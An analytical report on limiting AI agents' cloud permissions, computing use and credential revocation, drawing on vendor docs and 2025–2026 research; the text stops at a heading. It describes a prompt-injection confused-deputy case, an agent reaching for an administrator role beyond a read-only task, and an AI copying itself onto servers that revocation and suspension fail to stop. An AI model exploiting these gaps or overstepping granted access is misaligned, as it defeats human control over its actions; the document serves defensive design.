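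In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic wanted to use in place of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

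The testers also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence for consent fatigue, but fatigue seems to be the smaller part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Perhaps many didn't understand the commands, or assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment with none of their own work in it. People protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts.

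The published numbers suggest that a person would add little as a second line of defence. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might catch more, but the experiment didn't test that.

Outside the laboratory, many users have already stopped deciding whether to approve each action. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls working without prompts unsafe in most situations. An automated check is clearly better than no check, but it is itself an AI system,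 so where it replaces the prompts, the person decides only which setting to use.

### Should people decide the rules instead?

A common reply is that people should write the rules and save their attention for rare grants with large consequences, rather than judge individual requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take this view. They say that system designers or operators, never the AI agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of actions before the agent begins. Podala Narasimha's design lets an agent read data and propose changes freely, requires approval for direct changes to live systems, and blocks deletions on those systems. Each approval covers one exact command and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. Narasimha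 reports no measurements and acknowledges that some approval fatigue will remain.

Anthropic's data offer some support for this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People evidently read the plans, but it is less clear that they check them for danger, since a user may reject a plan because it would produce the wrong software.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow every command, and that another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python code. These users moved their decision from the request to the rule, as the reply recommends, but many of them used the rule to approve everything or nearly everything in advance. They are individual programmers who want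 to get on with their work, not a security team, and a company can set stricter rules centrally.

One incident at Anthropic shows another limit. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated check detected the mismatch and blocked it. The plan, "set up read-only billing access", would have seemed reasonable to a person approving it. The danger was in the choice of role, which appears only when the agent carries out the plan. Approving plans therefore works only if software compares each step with what the person agreed to. A fixed rule against attaching administrator roles would also have stopped Claude, if someone had written one.

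People can review high-impact grants carefully only if there are few enough of them. Suppose that 5.5% of the company's 109,000 machine identities have administrator privileges, the share that Cabra found on AWS. Reviewing these roughly 6,000 identities every quarter, at 20 minutes each, would take 2,000 hours per review. If the company cut the number to 300, it could spend half an hour on each and finish in 150 hours, about a month's work for one person. The 300 would have to include every identity that can create others, attach roles, edit the SPIRE register or add a trusted issuer, because any one of these could undo the reduction between reviews.

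## How tightly can a credential limit computing use?

On the large clouds, a credential can tightly limit the kind of server a program may start, but not how many it starts or how long they run. Quotas and spend limits can do that, but they apply to a whole account or project, so all the programs in it share them.

### A role for a training job

Suppose the company that trains AI models on AWS runs the same ten-hour job every night on four servers with eight AI chips each. An engineer gives the scheduling program a role meant to permit only this job.

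AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* shows how closely an engineer can match a program's permissions to its job. A policy can permit only the type of server the job needs, and it can restrict the region, the network and the disk images that servers may start from. It can require a label on each new server and let the program shut down only servers with that label. It can also require the program to use a launch template, which is a saved set of server settings.

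A role's policy can't limit how many servers the role creates. The action that creates servers starts "one or more" of them, so a role that permits four servers also permits four hundred. The policy can't limit how long the servers run either, because a condition on the date blocks only new requests and doesn't stop those already running.

Such a role can also permit more than it appears to. Permissions add up, so a policy that allows only one server type doesn't block the others if a second policy allows them, unless the company explicitly denies them. AWS also sells spare capacity at a discount as Spot servers. A rule that allows only certain labels on Spot requests doesn't stop a request with no label, and AWS calls this a "surprise inconsistency".

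Organisation-wide policies set similar limits. They grant no permissions, but an account's own administrators can't override them, so a company could use one to ban AI-chip servers in every account except the one for training. AWS also describes an organisation-wide policy that ties a server's credentials to that server, so a thief who copies them can't use them from another machine. These policies, too, limit the kind and place of use, but not the amount.

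### Quotas limit the amount

AWS measures server quotas in vCPUs (virtual versions of ordinary processors), not AI chips. Each quota covers a family of server types in one region, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips uses 192 vCPUs, so the nightly job's four servers need 768.

Suppose the company's quota is 3,072 vCPUs because its researchers sometimes run larger experiments. The scheduling program could then start 16 servers instead of four. If all 16 ran continuously for 30 days, they would use 11,520 server-hours, while the nightly job needs only 1,200. A separate account for the job, with a quota of 768 vCPUs, would lower the maximum to 2,880 server-hours. That is still more than twice what the job needs, because a quota limits how many vCPUs run at one time, not the total server-hours over a month.

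How tightly a quota limits computing also depends on its unit of measurement. A customer can switch between server types in a family without asking for a new quota. In AWS's example, a quota of 192 vCPUs covers either two older servers with eight A100 chips each or one newer server with eight B200 chips. The newer server has half as many chips but can do more than three times as many calculations per second as the two older ones combined. A quota approved for A100 servers can therefore allow much more computing without any new decision.

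New accounts start with low quotas. AWS's *On-Demand Instances*, in a 2024 edition for its regions in China, lists a default quota of zero for the family that includes AI-chip servers, so somebody has to request an increase before the first one can start. Later increases may not need a request. AWS re:Post's *Description of automatic increase of spot instance quotas*, a forum answer, quotes AWS as saying it monitors each customer's use and raises quotas automatically. AWS doesn't appear to publish its criteria, according to the same answer. If this still holds for AI-chip servers, a program that steadily uses more computing could raise its own quota.

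### Budgets limit spending, often late

The simplest budget only sends an alert. AWS updates the billing data behind its budgets at least once a day and warns that costs may pass the threshold before the customer is notified. If each server in the example costs $100 an hour, the nightly job costs $4,000. Sixteen servers would cost $38,400 in the first 24 hours, possibly before the alert arrived. If it arrived on a Friday evening and nobody read it until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the company would owe another $96,000.

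A budget can also trigger an action, such as stopping servers. This fails if the servers belong to a group that AWS keeps at a set size, because the scaling software restarts or replaces them. AWS advises adding a second action that removes the group's permission to start servers.

In July 2026 Google Cloud (2026) released a preview of a firmer limit on spending, called spend caps, which pause a service when its estimated cost passes a set amount. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the caps cover four services, including access to the Gemini models, but not ordinary rented servers. Each cap applies to one service in one project. Enforcement isn't instant, and the customer pays for any excess. Requests under way still finish, and continuously running resources keep adding charges. The caps should therefore work fairly well against a program that makes too many calls to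 a hosted model, but they wouldn't stop the 16 servers.

AWS has begun offering a broader spend limit to a small number of customers. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the new terms to 17 August 2026. When a project reaches its monthly limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources, including servers. Customers can also choose to block new launches about seven days before AWS expects the project to reach the limit, or to have the most expensive resources shut down about four days before. Because the second option selects by cost, it might well shut down the nightly training job and leave a smaller, unwanted program running. AWS aims the limits mainly at experiments and learning, and recommends them for live systems only if a short pause is acceptable.

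The two companies' limits also differ in how use resumes. A project owner has to raise the limit to restart a paused AWS project, so a person normally decides whether use resumes. Google Cloud lifts its caps automatically at the start of the next month. It also lets software manage caps through a programming interface, so a program with the right permission could raise its own cap. A cap is a human checkpoint only if the programs it limits lack that permission.

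| Layer | Kind of computing | Amount | Duration | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role's permissions and conditions | Yes, including server type and region | No | Only when new requests may start | No |
| Organisation-wide policy | Yes, across many accounts | No | Only when new requests may start | No |
| Quota | By server family and region | Yes, at any one time | No | Indirectly |
| Budget alert | No | No | No | No, it only warns |
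| Google Cloud spend cap | Four services, not rented servers | Indirectly | Blocks new use until the cap lifts | Yes, after a delay |
| AWS spend limit | Whole project | Indirectly | Stops running servers at the limit | Yes |

### Measuring excess permission

Measuring excess permission requires knowing both what an identity is allowed to do and what it needs to do. Cabra's figure for administrator privileges covers only what identities are allowed to do, and some of them may need those privileges.

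Connectors let AI assistants use services such as email. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM Research, compared the permissions that nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the actions they offered. Six requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested permissions covering 12 operations when five would have been enough. Its Gmail connector could change and delete messages, although the assistant offered only to read them. Claude's connectors for the same two services requested only the permissions they needed.

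This is a small sample from 2025, and the researchers used it to show the need for their own tool. The count also gives permission to read a label the same weight as permission to delete a message. These connectors can't start servers, so the result is better evidence of developers' habits than of how much computing is at risk. Still, two leading AI companies asked for more permission than they needed even though they knew exactly which actions each connector offered, so a company that doesn't know what its programs will do is unlikely to do better.

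There may also be no single "least" set of permissions. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations could be authorised in more than one way. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu's group chooses between sufficient sets by giving each permission a weight, but does not discuss whether the lowest-weight set is unique. Suppose a job could run either with permission to read all the company's training data and start one server, or with permission to read one file and start ten servers. The first set grants more access to data and the second grants more computing, so which is smaller depends on what the company most wants to protect.

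### Why AI agents make this harder

The engineer can write a narrow role for the nightly job because the job does the same thing every night. An AI agent told to "find out why last night's run failed and fix it" might only need to read a log, or it might need to replace a faulty disk image and restart four servers. It isn't clear which until the agent has started work.

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) adds that agents carry out chains of actions across several systems without a person approving each step. An operator could grant an agent every permission it might need, but that gives it far more access than most tasks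 require. The operator could instead make the agent ask whenever it needs a new permission, but that brings back the consent fatigue seen in Anthropic's experiment.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. In their example, an agent can write a report by processing approved records locally, or by fetching a wider set of data and sending it to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, but the task doesn't, because the first plan would do. They want the agent to look for a plan π that meets the user's standard of quality and whose required permissions, A(π), all lie within G, the permissions already granted:

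A(π) ⊆ G

An agent should ask for more only if it finds no plan that works with what it already has. For the failed training run, it would try to reuse its existing servers before asking for new ones.

Zhou and Zhang also suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent first gets limited access to investigate, then proposes a plan with any extra permissions it needs. This suits the failed run, since reading logs is cheap and fairly harmless, while starting servers isn't. But the method relies on the agent to propose the less intrusive plan, and a person who sees only one plan can't easily tell whether a better one exists.

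### Permission for one task

Most systems grant permission for a type of action. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user at another service. OAuth can let a program make transfers, but it doesn't limit the program to transferring $100 to Bob. The paper's system, also called PAuth, works out the exact operations implied by a user's written request and permits only those. In the cloud, this approach could permit "start four servers for tonight's run" instead of "start servers", adding the number missing from the AWS role.

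In tests reported in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. The tests used a benchmark that the researchers introduced with the system, so the perfect score probably overstates how well PAuth would do elsewhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a request can be ambiguous, and that an attacker who alters it might obtain broader permission than the user intended. It adds that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends that they report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

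MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, grants an agent permissions for a session, starting with none. When the user asks for something, the agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks up which permissions would cover each step. For each set of permissions that covers the whole plan, it adds up the number of operations each permission allows, and it chooses the set with the lowest total. This favours narrow permissions. The user can refuse the chosen permissions or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. Session permissions expire when the session ends.

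In tests on invented requests for ten real applications, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also asked AI models to choose the permissions. Three commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's choice in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. When the models chose wrongly, they often granted too much. Newer models would probably do better, but MiniScope's fixed calculation also has the advantage that an attacker can't change its result through persuasion.

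Over three simulated months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Even 18% could cause fatigue in a company with thousands of agents. A user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing confirmation requests, but by then the agent had permanent access to everything it had asked for.

A limit on one task also needs a count shared by all the agents working on it. If a person approves four servers and the agent hands the job to two helpers, each with permission for four, the helpers can start eight without either breaking its own limit. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem when two agents each buy an item and the user wanted only one. They solve it by checking what remains and reserving it in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item. An AWS quota already uses a shared count, but it covers the whole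 account rather than a single task.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

MiniScope gives the agent a session token that is useless at the outside service, never the user's real credentials. It checks each call and attaches the real credential only if the user's permissions cover it. An intermediary like this can also read the details of a request, including the number of servers. A company could have it refuse any request for more than four servers, or any request made while four are already running, even though the underlying AWS role has no such limit.

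Podala Narasimha describes a comparable check within Kubernetes. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program run, but can't stop it from setting that number to zero. A second rule that checks the content of the change can prevent this, and the same kind of rule could set a maximum. The Kubernetes control system enforces the rule, so it works even if an agent steals a token and bypasses the intermediary. The proposal includes no measurements.

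Kodathala (2026) tested an intermediary in *aiAuthZ*. Each user message carries a signature, and the intermediary, which runs on a separate machine, allows an action only if that user is permitted to perform it. Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 AI models. Models that completed all the tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the intermediary in place, no attack succeeded against any model. In a separate banking test, the intermediary blocked all seven of the attacker's calls but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

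These results hold only for calls that go through the intermediary. When Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools on, the model used those tools and never contacted the intermediary. A company that puts an intermediary in front of its cloud account also has to remove any AWS keys the agent could find on the machine where it runs.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to update a computer's billing records. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

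AI agents are especially easy to confuse because their instructions and the material they read are both text. Suppose the company replaces its scheduling program with an agent that reads job requests from a shared list. A contractor who isn't allowed to start servers adds a request that claims to come from the head of research, and the agent asks AWS for 16 servers. AWS starts them because the credential is valid and the request is for a permitted server type, in the right region and within the quota.

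*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software for building agents and found that by default it controlled which tools an agent had but didn't check each call to them. Podala Narasimha proposes that the agent present a token naming both itself and the person it acts for, and that only actions allowed to both be permitted. The contractor's request would then fail. Kodathala's signatures have a similar effect, but Kodathala acknowledges that they don't help if an attacker's text misleads an agent working for an authorised user. If the head of research asks the agent to read a web page containing hidden instructions, the agent acts on those instructions with the head of research's permissions.

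Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem, in which a credential leaves out details of what the user approved. In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that allows sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would still accept a message to Bob. Similarly, someone may approve ten hours of training on four servers, while the AWS role records only that the program may start servers of that type.

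More detailed permissions would help limit the number of servers and the hours, but not what the servers are used for. AWS can check who is making a request and what they want to start, but the request looks the same whether the server will train the company's model, mine cryptocurrency or run unauthorised copies of an AI system. Restricting servers to approved disk images comes closest to limiting their purpose, though a program in an approved image may be able to download other software once it is running. If an AI system used the training role to copy itself, nothing in the role would stop it from starting servers until the quota blocked the seventeenth.

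## How fast can access be withdrawn?

A cloud provider can usually stop a credential from making new requests within seconds or minutes. Stopping the servers already started with that credential is a separate job, and it can take much longer because somebody has to find them first.

### Deleting a key

The simplest way to withdraw access is to delete the key. A deleted key can keep working for a while, though, because a large provider checks keys on many servers around the world, and the deletion reaches some of them later than others.

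In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured this delay for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a thief whose request fails can keep trying. Google tells customers on its deletion screen that a deleted key can't make requests, but closed Leon's report as "won't fix".

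These plain API keys give access to services such as Gemini and Maps. A program that starts servers on Google Cloud would normally use a service account key, and Google stopped accepting those about five seconds after Leon deleted them. Leon also cites research by Eduard Agavriloae in which a deleted AWS key worked for about four more seconds, which was long enough to create new credentials with it.

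Deleting a key may not end access immediately, because programs often exchange keys for temporary tokens. According to Google Cloud's instructions for compromised credentials, a service account's tokens exist separately from the key and can't be revoked. They last up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed longer lifetimes.

### Blocking an identity or its tokens

Google Cloud tells customers to make such tokens useless by disabling or deleting the service account, or by adding a policy that denies its requests. A customer who disables the account should wait for the old tokens to expire before re-enabling it, since a stolen token could otherwise start working again.

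According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes two minutes to apply everywhere but can take seven minutes or longer. Many companies grant permissions to groups and cut off an identity by removing it from the group. Removal typically takes several minutes but can take hours, and it is generally slower than adding an identity.

AWS lets an administrator deny all tokens issued for a role before a cut-off time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, a button adds a policy that checks each token's issue time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to catch tokens issued while the policy is still spreading through its systems. Programs that are still allowed to use the role can then get new tokens. A thief with a key that gives access to the role can do the same, unless the company also deletes that key.

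An administrator can block everything a temporary AWS credential is allowed to do before it expires, because AWS checks the permissions behind it at every request. The credential itself stays valid until it expires. In that narrow sense, AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* is right that nobody can revoke these credentials once AWS has issued them. But customers can't change the permissions of the root user, or of certain temporary credentials created by the root user, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

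A temporary credential works until it expires unless someone intervenes. Credentials for an AWS role last one hour by default, but customers can extend this to 12 hours.

### Why a signed token can outlive its account

AWS can refuse an unexpired token because it looks up the current permissions. Many other services accept self-contained tokens, which list the holder's identity, permissions and expiry time and carry the issuer's signature. The service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service will accept an unexpired token even if the issuer has since disabled the account.

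When an administrator disables an account and cancels its sessions in Microsoft's identity system, a thief can't get new tokens, but a token already stolen can work for up to 90 minutes, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) by the security company ERNW.

Services could check the token with its issuer on every request, but Microsoft considers the overhead too high. It also tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

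### Warnings between services

The issuer can also warn other services when something changes. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved three specifications for this. They include the Shared Signals Framework, which covers how systems deliver security messages to each other, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which covers messages about changes to a session, such as its cancellation. If the company disabled its scheduling program, its identity system could warn the cloud provider, which could then refuse the program's token before it expired.

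The standards work, but few services that matter for computing power seem to use them yet. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports a successful test of eight implementations, two of them from the same company. Google's implementation passed as a sender of warnings but has no result as a receiver, and neither AWS nor Microsoft is listed. A further specification, meant to make different companies' products work together, isn't final because the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

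Microsoft has its own system based on CAEP. ERNW found that 33 (4.5%) of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could read supported the system. That share understates the system's importance because the 33 include heavily used services such as Teams and Exchange Online. However, Azure Resource Manager, which customers use to create servers in Microsoft's cloud, showed no sign of support.

Where the system works, it is fairly fast. Teams and SharePoint usually rejected a token 10 to 40 seconds after a change, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW measured each case only three times, so these are rough figures.

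ERNW tested tokens issued to people, but coverage for programs is narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, an interface to data such as mail and files. It also excludes managed identities, which Azure creates and manages for programs. For now, a program can be cut off from a company's email after a warning, but apparently not from the system that creates the company's servers.

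The warning system can also make a theft worse, because Microsoft lets the tokens it covers last up to 28 hours, expecting to cancel them if something goes wrong. If nobody notices the theft and no warning goes out, the thief can use the token for up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes. ERNW found these longer lifetimes at only seven of the 33 services.

### What keeps running

All these methods only block new requests, so Google Cloud's instructions cover clean-up separately. After revoking the credential, the customer should search the logs for everything the identity did, then delete any servers, storage or service accounts that shouldn't exist. Google Cloud says servers need especially quick action.

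Disabling a service account cuts off the programs that use it from the company's other cloud resources. A training job that reads its data from cloud storage would probably fail soon afterwards. A program that mines cryptocurrency, or an AI model already loaded into a server's memory, may need nothing more from the account and could keep running.

A thief may also have used the identity to create more credentials. Google Cloud tells customers to look for new service account keys, new user accounts and new SSH keys, which allow direct login to a server. It also tells them to check who can generate tokens and remove that permission from anyone who shouldn't have it. On AWS, denying a role's old tokens doesn't affect long-term keys, so a thief who had used the role to create a new user with its own key would keep that access. If the thief had attached a second role to a new server, the server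 would also keep receiving new tokens for that role automatically.

### A stolen key and a stolen token

In this hypothetical timeline, the company runs its training job on Google Cloud and replaces its service account keys every 90 days. In one version, a thief copies a key with 80 days left. In another, the thief gets only a one-hour token with 40 minutes left. Either way, the thief immediately starts 16 servers at $100 an hour each. Staff notice after 24 hours and need another six to find and stop the servers.

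| Time since theft | 90-day key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 80 days left; thief starts 16 servers | 40 minutes left; thief starts 16 servers |
| 0:40 | Key still works | Token expires |
| 24:00 | Staff delete the key and block the account | Staff block the account |
| 24:02 | Block takes effect | Block takes effect, with no live token to stop |
| 30:00 | Staff stop all 16 servers | Staff stop all 16 servers |
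| Time in which the thief could start servers | 24 hours 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Cost of the servers | $48,000 | $48,000 |

The token's short lifetime gave the thief much less time to start servers, but 40 minutes was enough, so the bill was the same. About $9,600 of the bill came after staff withdrew access. If the token also allowed the thief to create a new key, the thief would have just as much time as before.

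If staff had noticed the theft after ten minutes, the block would have taken effect at 12 minutes, well before the token expired. Expiry therefore helps most when a company is slow to notice a theft. Slow detection is common enough that some leaked keys stay valid for years.

### Withdrawal across a chain of agents

AI agents complicate withdrawal because one agent can get its authority from several others. Suppose a planning agent and a repair agent both ask a server agent to start servers, and the server agent passes some of the work to a helper. If someone withdraws the planning agent's delegation, should the server agent stop?

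*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that in such cases an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid chain of delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. Zhou and Zhang include this rule in their November 2026 survey. Under the rule, the server agent should continue because the repair agent still authorises it. A system that cancelled everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop both the server agent and its helper.

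Revocation can also miss an agent it should stop. Suppose the planning agent were the only source of authority and the helper belonged to another company. A system that could cancel delegations only within its own company would stop the server agent but not the helper.

Liu and colleagues write the correct set of agents to cut off as:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of delegations, e is the delegation being withdrawn, and reach(G) is the set of agents with a valid chain in G. The backslash means "without". T contains the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal but not after.

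When someone withdraws several delegations at once, the system has to calculate their combined effect. If both the planning agent's and the repair agent's delegations are withdrawn, the server agent should stop. A system that considered each withdrawal separately would find another valid chain each time and stop no agents. In randomly generated networks, considering withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have been stopped in about 21% of cases.

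Liu and colleagues also tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for AI agents. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had a second source of authority, VERA kept that agent working, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it. This result follows almost automatically from the rule. A more informative finding is that agents with several sources of authority appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, though the researchers designed those workflows themselves.

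VERA determines whose authority should be withdrawn, but it doesn't transmit that decision. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of operations an agent can still carry out before the withdrawal takes effect as v(TTL + δ), where v is its rate of operations, TTL is how long its authority lasts without a new check, and δ is the delivery delay. At two operations a second, a five-minute lifetime and a two-minute delay would allow 840 operations.

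Under this rule, a person who withdraws a delegation can't assume that the agent will stop, because someone else's delegation may keep it running. To stop the agent altogether, the person has to revoke the agent itself.

AWS has a simpler tool for chains of roles within its own cloud. A program can carry a label called a source identity when it takes on a role, and the label stays the same if the program then moves to another role. An administrator can block every session with that label without disturbing other users of the same roles. This works only if someone set up the label before the incident.

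Zhou and Zhang point out that even immediate withdrawal doesn't cancel a request an agent has already submitted. If the server agent asks for four servers and the connection drops before it gets an answer, revoking its credential prevents a second attempt, but somebody still has to check with the cloud provider whether the first one worked.

### Why companies hesitate

A company that discovers a stolen key often doesn't know what else depends on it. Disabling a service account immediately cuts off every program that uses it, so Google Cloud advises security teams to contact the project's owner and identify the affected resources before deleting the account. If the account has no known owner, the team has nobody to contact. AWS warns that denying a role's tokens affects everyone using the role and can cause them to lose unsaved work.

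Shared credentials make the decision to withdraw access harder. If ten agents use one key and one misbehaves, deleting the key stops all ten. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran AI agents on shared API keys.

Google Cloud says the safe way to replace a key is to create a new one, install it everywhere, disable the old key to check that nothing breaks, and only then delete the old key. This avoids an outage, but a thief keeps access until the company disables the old key. In the illustration, the thief's servers cost $1,600 an hour. A company that would lose $50,000 for each hour of downtime might reasonably spend a few hours looking for a safer way to remove the thief, unless the key also gave access to valuable data.

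### Suspending the whole account

A provider can suspend a whole account without first finding its servers and credentials. This happened on 19 May 2026 to Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says that Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account in an automated action that affected many customers. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension, so this account comes from Railway alone.

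Railway detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and Google Cloud restored access to the account at 22:29. Elsewhere, the report lists the suspension at 22:20, which seems inconsistent with failures at 22:10. In either case, the suspension lasted at most about 20 minutes, while the outage lasted about eight hours. Restoring the account didn't restart the servers or reconnect their disks. The last disks were ready at 23:54, the servers began to recover at 01:30, and Railway was still restoring some customers' programs after 04:00.

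Railway also ran programs on AWS and on its own machines. The suspension didn't stop those programs, but Railway's network relied on Google Cloud to find them. Once the network's stored routes expired, users couldn't reach them either.

Suspension would have stopped the thief's 16 servers in the illustration without anyone having to find them, but it would also have stopped everything else the company ran there. Railway's suspension took down the services of customers who may not have known that they depended on Google Cloud. It wasn't much of a human checkpoint either, since software carried it out, Google warned none of the affected customers beforehand, and people stepped in afterwards to reverse it.

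Railway now plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup and to spread its databases across AWS and its own machines. This is a sensible response to the outage, but it also means no single provider could shut Railway down. If many companies do the same, suspending an account will become a less effective way to stop a program that runs in several places.

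## What do leaked and stolen credentials show?

An API key or an ordinary token works for anyone who has it, so a stranger who finds a leaked one can start servers if its permissions allow that. The provider sees a valid credential, and its records show the owner's program rather than the stranger.

AWS keys are a partial exception. The program never sends the secret part, so someone who intercepts a request doesn't learn it. But the secret is usually stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can also sign requests.

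### How many secrets leak?

The largest regular count of leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers 1.94 billion commits (saved sets of changes to code) that people and programs published on GitHub in 2025. It counts a record 28.65 million new secrets in them, such as API keys, passwords and private keys, 34% more than in 2024. The total rose because more code was published, as the number of commits grew by 43% while the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

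Many of these secrets probably don't work. GitGuardian recognises the keys of known services by their format, uses machine learning to find others, and filters out strings that only look like secrets. It can test a secret only if it has a checker for that service. In one sample, 8.8% of 24,008 secrets in files that connect AI models to outside tools worked, as did about 12% of roughly 80,000 found on company servers that were open to the internet by mistake. These samples may not be typical, but if a similar share of the main total worked, that would be roughly three million secrets.

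GitGuardian also found 1.28 million secrets for AI services, 81% more than the year before. Some of that increase may come from the many detectors for AI services that GitGuardian added in 2025.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in about 32% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In 28% of incidents inside companies, employees had pasted credentials into chat messages, support tickets or shared documents, and no code was involved.

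*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the landing pages of about ten million websites as a browser would have loaded them in September 2025. It tested possible keys for 14 services by sending each service a harmless request, such as asking AWS which account a key belongs to. About two million strings looked like keys, but only 1,748 worked. Most of the rest were never keys, because one search pattern also matched ordinary tracking codes.

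The working keys included 283 for AWS, 73 for Microsoft's Azure and 181 for OpenAI. The AWS keys appeared on 4,693 sites, about 17 per key, partly because many sites load the same code from an outside supplier. The test didn't show what each key allowed, so it's unknown how many of the AWS keys could start a server.

### How long do they keep working?

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. GitGuardian sometimes shortens this to "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which is wrong because the sample excludes secrets that didn't work in the first place.

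A year earlier the figure was nearly 70%. Owners therefore withdrew only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets during 2025. At that pace, withdrawing half of those still working would take around eight years.

Demir and colleagues found that working keys had been on websites for 12 months on average. They searched older copies of the same pages, going back up to five years, for the first 15 characters of each key. This method favours long exposures, because a key that its owner withdrew after a week was unlikely to be in the sample. However, the study also found 1,515 apparent AWS keys, of which 81% no longer worked, mostly because their owners had revoked or replaced them. Owners seem to deal with many leaked keys fairly soon but leave others alone for years.

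Warning organisations about exposed keys helps. After the researchers emailed 2,435 affected organisations, about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks. But anyone who copied a key before it was taken off a page can keep using it until the owner revokes it. GitGuardian saw companies close off exposed servers but leave the credentials on them active.

### Does AI-written code leak more?

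GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a co-author contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13, the same as the human rate.

These numbers aren't quite consistent, because an average of 3.2% for the year can't be higher than the worst month's rate. The rise and fall are more believable than the exact size of the gap. From April, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits, so its leak rate per line may have been close to normal. The comparison also doesn't separate the tool's effect from its users' effect, and many of those users may have been new to programming.

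GitGuardian links the improvement to a new Claude model released in September 2025. Even if AI tools now leak credentials at about the human rate, they still increase the number of leaks because they increase the amount of code.

### How soon does someone use a leaked key?

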